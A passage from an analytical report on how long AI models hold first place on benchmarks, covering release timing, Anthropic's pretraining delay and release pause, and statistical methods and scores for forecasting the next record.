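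**Smaller releases** have shortened the gaps more clearly. OpenAI took the lead with four successive models between December 2025 and April 2026. If it had saved all of that progress for the last one, GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro would have led for 79 days, until February, and Claude Opus 4.6 for the next 77, based on Epoch AI's July scores. The average lead over that period would have been 78 days instead of 39, unless another model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had taken the lead. Frequent releases also kept OpenAI in first place, which gave it a reason not to wait.

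### Do companies time releases to answer a rival?

Some releases come so close together that companies may be timing them around their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both released leading models on 5 February 2026, and Fable 5.1 came out a day before GPT-6 Astra. A company can bring forward or hold back a model that is almost ready.

Coincidence is also plausible. If two companies each released a major model every three months on unrelated dates, an average of about 0.36 pairs of releases would fall within a day of each other in the roughly 980 days from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5.2. The chance of two or more such pairs would be about 5%, or about 20% if each company released a model every two months. These percentages make coincidence look less likely than it is, because the calculation was done only after the close release dates had been noticed. Release dates alone are weak evidence of deliberate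 timing. Internal schedules showing that a company changed its date after learning of a rival's plans would be much stronger evidence.

Moving a release by a few days has almost no effect on the average gap, because it shortens one lead and lengthens the one next to it by the same amount.

### What happens when one company delays?

In November 2026, Anthropic deliberately postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents this and other steps as first moves towards rules he wants for the whole industry. The extra time is mainly for improving alignment and protecting the model's parameters from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved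 more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is slightly less than the average lead on the ECI, and at the recent pace it equals about 1.8 points of progress. What such a delay does to the gaps depends on what rivals have ready. These examples show what would have happened if three earlier models had come out six weeks late, using Epoch AI's July scores and assuming that rivals kept to their schedules and no other model stepped in:

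| Delayed model | Actual leads (days) | Leads after the delay (days) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56, then 28 | 56, then 28 | Claude Opus 4.6 takes the lead on the same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42, then 23 | 65 | GPT-5.2 Pro comes out first and scores higher |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28, then 49 | 70, then 7 | No rival is ready, so the record comes six weeks late |

Only the delay to Gemini 3 Pro changes the average, because it removes a record. The delay to GPT-5.4 Pro makes one lead much longer and the next much shorter.

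A delay in training is even less likely than a delayed release to appear in the gaps. Research continues during the delay, so a model that starts training in January can use methods that were not ready in November. A company can also keep improving models it has already pretrained. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay is real without the original schedule.

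The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this estimate slightly too low. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. It estimates that if Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

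Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait can have a larger effect than the longer training delay because it recurs with each new AI model. But its effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts concern distant capabilities and depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, so they do not predict when the next benchmark record will fall.

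Anthropic's pause on releases could affect the public record sooner, especially if it lasts. Anthropic set three of the four new records between GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Without Anthropic's models, GPT-5.5 Pro might have led for 133 days, until GPT-6 Astra, and Astra for about 74 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra. The average lead would have risen from 50 days to just over 100. Because the scores are rounded, GPT-5.6 Sol may have narrowly beaten GPT-5.5 Pro in July, in which case the average would have been about 69 days.

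Earlier pauses had no obvious effect on the gaps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026). By early September, Anthropic had also made "temporary pace changes", as former OpenAI employee Steven Adler described them to Fortune (2026). Yet leads between April and November averaged 50 days, almost the same as before. The pauses may have been too short to matter, or their effects may not yet have reached released models.

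Many people in the industry doubt that companies will slow down much on their own. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, warns that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Adler called for predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause, because its rivals would keep advancing.

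If every leading company postponed its releases by six weeks at the same time, no rival would be left to set the next record during the delay, so one gap would grow from the average of 49 days to 91. Later gaps would return to their previous length unless the companies also progressed more slowly from then on.

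## Can the date of the next record be forecast?

Forecasters can roughly estimate the probability of a new record within the next few weeks or months, but they can't predict the date precisely. They have had more success predicting benchmark scores. Nobody seems to have published a test of predicted record dates on machine learning benchmarks.

### One model for size and another for timing

Erdil and Sevilla modeled the size of the next improvement separately from its timing. They built both models on speedrunning records, which have long histories, but applied only the size model to machine learning.

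For speedruns, the size model is

log log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) = *α* + *β* log *t* + *ε*,

where *R*ₜ is the *t*-th record time and *ε* is random error. If a player cuts a record from 100 seconds to 98, the inner logarithm is about 0.02, or roughly the percentage improvement. The equation makes a typical improvement proportional to *t*^*β*. When *β* is −1, the tenth improvement is about a tenth as large as the first. Each game category has its own *α* and *β*, but the model treats these as draws from a common distribution, so a category with few records borrows information from the rest.

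Machine learning benchmarks need a different scale, because an error rate must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a speedrun time has no upper limit. Erdil and Sevilla used log odds:

log(*σ*⁻¹(*R*ₜ) − *σ*⁻¹(*R*ₜ₊₁)) = *α* + *β* log *t* + *ε*, with *σ*⁻¹(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Here *R*ₜ is the *t*-th record error rate. The average *α* was −1.545 and the average *β* was −0.573. With those values, a typical first improvement cuts a 20% error rate to 16.8%, while a typical tenth improvement cuts the same rate only to 19.1%. About 95% of improvements should fall between an eighth of the typical size and eight times that size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that jumps ten times as large as recent ones happen at most about once in fifty records.

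The timing model is simpler:

log(*T*ₜ₊₁ − *T*ₜ) = *ζ* + *γt* + *ε*.

*T*ₜ is the date of the *t*-th record, *ζ* sets the typical gap, and *γ* sets how fast gaps grow. If *γ* is 0.03, each gap is about 3% longer than the last, so gaps are about a third longer after ten records. Erdil and Sevilla fitted this equation to one category at a time, using at least 15 records. If *γ* was positive, they drew future gaps from the fitted equation. Otherwise, they drew at random from the category's past gaps, because they did not believe gaps would keep shrinking exponentially.

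### What the tests covered

Erdil and Sevilla tested the two models together on all 25 speedrunning categories. They ran simulations starting from each record between the 15th and the 45th, and compared the simulated record eight weeks later with the real one. The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. Sevilla had posed this problem in 2021 but failed to beat that baseline.

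The improvement of about a fifth is statistically solid, but it doesn't show how much the timing model contributed. A comparison with a forecast that kept the size model but assumed a constant rate of records would have shown this. Every forecast also began on the day a record was set, whereas someone forecasting on an ordinary date has to account for how long the current record has already stood. However, the error would have been lower if each forecast had averaged many simulated histories instead of using only one.

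For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size from the earlier ones. The second column below gives more weight to large misses:

| Forecast | L² error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Improvements shrink exponentially | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Improvements shrink by a power law | 16.93% | 10.61% |

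This test covers only the size of the next improvement, given that a new record was set, and not its timing. The baseline predicted no improvement, so it was always wrong, and its mean absolute error equals the average improvement. A forecast based on each benchmark's average past improvement would have been a stronger baseline. On speedruns, the size model's error was 3.20%, compared with 3.32% for the best moving average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The machine learning histories were too short for a good comparison of this kind.

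Short histories can also suggest a limit that longer ones do not. A *β* below −1 implies that records approach a limit they can never pass. In speedrunning, the average *β* was −1.30 when fitted to the first ten records in each category, and its 95% interval excluded −1. When fitted to the first 50, it was −0.93, which implies no limit. Erdil and Sevilla read the machine learning value of about −0.5 as a sign that benchmarks were far from saturation, but no benchmark in their data had more than 14 records.

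Later studies have also tested forecasts of scores. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways of predicting a benchmark score in the next month or year. Repeating the most recent score gave an average error about a third lower for yearly forecasts, and a fifth lower for monthly ones, than using the average of all past scores. For a record, repeating the latest value is the same as Erdil and Sevilla's baseline of no change, so a method can forecast scores well without ever predicting that a record will be broken.

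*Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models predict research outcomes, includes a task on the following year's best scores. In this task, models predict a range of scores instead of a date. The task had no results at publication because the year wasn't over.

### Three forecasts of a new leader

Suppose someone wants to know whether a new model will take first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) within four weeks, or within eight.

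The simplest assumption is that records are broken at a constant rate, so the chance of a new leader doesn't depend on how long the current one has led. If the median lead is seven weeks, the chance of a new leader within *w* weeks is 1 − 2^(−*w*/7), which gives 33% within four weeks and 55% within eight.

These figures are probably too low. At a constant rate, a median lead of seven weeks implies a mean of ten, but the actual mean since February 2024 is also about seven. Calculating the rate from the mean instead gives 44% and 68%. The results differ because leads have varied less in length than they would at a constant rate.

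**Waits that grow with the time already waited** lead to a different forecast. In Yin and Wang's model, the ratio of the further wait to the time since the last record follows a fixed distribution when the wait is short compared with the whole history:

P(wait exceeds *w*) = 1/(1 + *w*/*q*),

where *q* is the time since the last record. If the last record is two weeks old, the chance of a new one within four weeks is 67%. If it is ten weeks old, the chance is 29%.

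Yin and Wang derived this rule for attempts, not weeks. Converting it to weeks would be harmless if attempts arrived at a steady rate, because *w*/*q* would be the same in either unit. But few models are serious attempts at first place, and a company that has just released its best model rarely has a better one ready the next week. The rule also implies that a new record is almost certain immediately after the last one, when *q* is close to zero.

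Erdil and Sevilla's timing method can serve as a check. Leads have become slightly shorter since mid-2024, so their method would draw from past leads, of which there were 16 between the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. For a lead of a given age, only past leads that lasted at least that long are relevant.

| Method | Two-week-old lead ends within 4 weeks | Within 8 weeks | Ten-week-old lead ends within 4 weeks | Within 8 weeks |
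|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, seven-week median | 33% | 55% | 33% | 55% |
| Waits grow with age | 67% | 80% | 29% | 44% |
| Past ECI leads | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The last two methods give opposite predictions. On the ECI, a new lead has usually lasted at least a few more weeks, while a long-standing one has usually ended soon.

**Extrapolating the trend** uses the scores as well as the dates. Fable 5.2 has 174 points, and the best score has been rising by about 16 points a year. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 169 points in September, the trend reaches 174 around 26 December 2026. Starting from the 162 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, it reaches 174 around 22 January 2027, so the choice of starting model alone moves the date by four weeks.

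The slope is uncertain too. On an earlier scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If the ECI trend has the same relative uncertainty, a gain of five points takes between 94 and 139 days. Ho and colleagues also warn that extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend and would fail to predict a slowdown.

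The trend only shows when a typical new model would be good enough to lead. Somebody still has to release one, so the forecast needs release plans. In early December 2026, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks earlier. Here is how a forecaster might combine such facts into a four-week estimate, with invented probabilities:

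| Company | Chance of releasing a new top model | Chance that it would take the lead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Google | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Anthropic | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| All others | 20% | 5% | 1% |

If the companies act independently, the chance that none of them takes the lead is 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.955 × 0.99, or 78%, so the chance of a new leader is 22%. News that Anthropic was about to resume releases could raise its chance of a release from 5% to 40%, which would raise the chance of a new leader to 48%. Over a few weeks, one company's release decision affects the forecast more than any plausible error in the trend.

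### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 33% forecast scores 0.45 if a new leader appears and 0.11 if none does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A small test of timing is to ask, on each of the 872 days from 20 June 2024 to 8 November 2026, whether a new ECI leader would appear in the next 28 days. One did for 47% of those days.

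| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Waits grow with age | 0.37 |
| Constant rate, seven-week median (33%) | 0.27 |
| Constant rate, seven-week mean (44%) | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| 26% in the first four weeks of a lead, 66% afterwards | 0.21 |

The rule based on Yin and Wang's model does much worse than a coin toss. During the first four weeks of a lead, it gives at least a 50% chance of a new leader within 28 days, but one followed only 26% of the time. For older leads it gives less than 50%, but a new leader followed 66% of the time. Including GPT-4's year-long lead wouldn't make the rule better than the 33% forecast, because it scores slightly worse over that lead, 0.14 against 0.13.

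The last row of the table has an unfair advantage, since its two percentages come from the same leads it is scored on. The data also contain only 16 leads, however many days they cover, and some of the dates depend on which version of the scores one uses. Still, the test is good evidence against applying the attempt-based rule to the calendar, though not against applying it to attempts.

A question with a deadline, such as "Will there be a new leader by 2 January?", can be answered on that date whether or not the current lead has ended. Forecasts of the whole distribution of dates need another scoring method, because the true date may still be unknown. The usual method is a logarithmic score. If the lead has ended, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that end date. If the lead is still open, the score uses the probability that the lead would last at least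 this long.

Suppose someone made two forecasts on 23 November, when Fable 5.2 was two weeks old, and the model still led on 5 December. The lead had an 84% chance of lasting those 12 days under a constant rate with a seven-week median, and a 54% chance under the age rule. The result therefore favours the constant rate by about 1.6 to 1, even though the lead has not ended. Scoring forecasts only after a lead ends would discard this evidence. It would also favour forecasters who predict short leads, because short leads are scored first.

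The question must also specify which version of the index counts. The July scores reversed the order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so a bet on whether GPT-5.5 Pro would lose first place by the end of June could have been settled either way, depending on when somebody checked the index.

### A real forecast of a lasting lead

FutureSearch, an AI-based forecasting service, has estimated when OpenAI will release a model that leads on most major language model benchmarks at once for at least four weeks. The forecast discusses Fable 5.2 and treats GPT-6.2 as unreleased, so it dates from between 9 and 17 November 2026.

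| Probability that it has happened | Date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 January 2027 |
| 25% | 15 June 2027 |
| 50% | 31 March 2028 |
| 75% | 31 December 2030 |
| 90% | Never |

OpenAI had stronger unreleased models, which favored an early date. Against an early date, FutureSearch cited fast competition, with major releases every two to six weeks, and OpenAI's willingness to hold models back. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did badly on alignment tests.

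These dates imply a fairly steady chance of about 4% a month up to the median, and half that afterward. A constant rate with the same median would put the 75% point in August 2029, 16 months earlier than FutureSearch does. A falling rate makes sense here because nobody knows how hard the criterion is to meet. If several years pass without a qualifying model, the most likely explanation is that the criterion is very hard to meet, so the remaining wait should be longer.

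FutureSearch treats the four-week requirement as a severe obstacle. The ECI gives little support for this, since all 11 OpenAI models that took the lead between September 2024 and September 2026 kept it for at least four weeks. Leading on most individual benchmarks is a much stricter condition than leading an index, and probably accounts for more of the delay.

The first test of the forecast came within days, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis compared it with Fable 5.2 on six tests in its announcement. GPT-6.2 Astra was first in scientific computing tasks, 3D design and robotics, and second to Fable 5.2 in physics, factual knowledge and HLE-Diamond. It also came first on GDPx, a benchmark of valuable professional work, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Including GDPx would raise its count from three out of six,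 which is not a majority, to four out of seven. Whether the forecast turns out right could therefore depend on which benchmarks a judge considers major. The model could complete its four weeks in mid-December at the earliest.

How far to trust AI forecasters on such questions is disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now match superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that the humans still lead the overall ranking, and that most of the questions settled so far are short-term and have plenty of data. Neither result is much help in judging a forecast whose median is 16 months away.

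### How well have people predicted benchmark scores?

At the end of 2024, a survey asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of the 421 participants with what happened:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
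| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 raised the top scores on FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% while the survey was open, so some participants had an easier task than it appears from the starting scores in the table. The median forecasts were still good, except for Cybench. Several participants had wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were more about reporting than about ability.

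The participants were mostly early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Other groups did worse. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups, many of them from LEAP, a regular survey panel. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

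| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

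Todd made the two benchmark forecasts after joining the panel in August 2025, and they were higher than most. The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the earlier survey's correct prediction for the end of 2025. Todd also expected 97% in 2030, which models had almost reached by September 2026.

These misses are not fully independent. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on nearly every benchmark for the same reason.

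Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% is only about a quarter as large on the log-odds scale. Epoch AI's curves for converting ECI points into benchmark scores are S-shaped, so a slightly better model gets a much higher score where a curve is steep. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

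Forecasting with log odds helps only if the starting score is right. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later, an increase of about 3.5 in log odds. At that pace it would have reached nearly 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Starting from o3's 24%, which came out in the same month as the 2%, gives a forecast of only about 55%.

Dates have been harder to predict than scores. In a December 2024 survey, also cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

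### Why a good score forecast can miss the date

A forecast of the score on a given date predicts the total improvement by then, but not how many records it will take to get there. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and it would have been just as accurate whether the score had risen in one jump or in ten small steps.

At 16 points a year, the best ECI score should rise by about 1.2 points in four weeks. From early 2024 to April 2026, new leaders improved on the old ones by 2.15 points on average. If that continues, the expected number of records in four weeks is 0.57, which gives a 44% chance of at least one if records arrive at a constant rate. If every step were as large as Fable 5.2's five points, the chance would be only 22%. A forecast of no change over the four weeks would be off by just 1.2 points on average, but it would rule out a record.

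When progress is slow, a small error in the predicted score can also mean a large error in the date. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only seven points too high. But the record was still 80.9% in February 2026 and had passed 88% by July, so it reached the predicted score between two and seven months late.

Finally, a model can set a record only if someone tests it. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but neither had been evaluated. Even if a forecaster had correctly predicted what those models could do, there would have been no record to confirm it.
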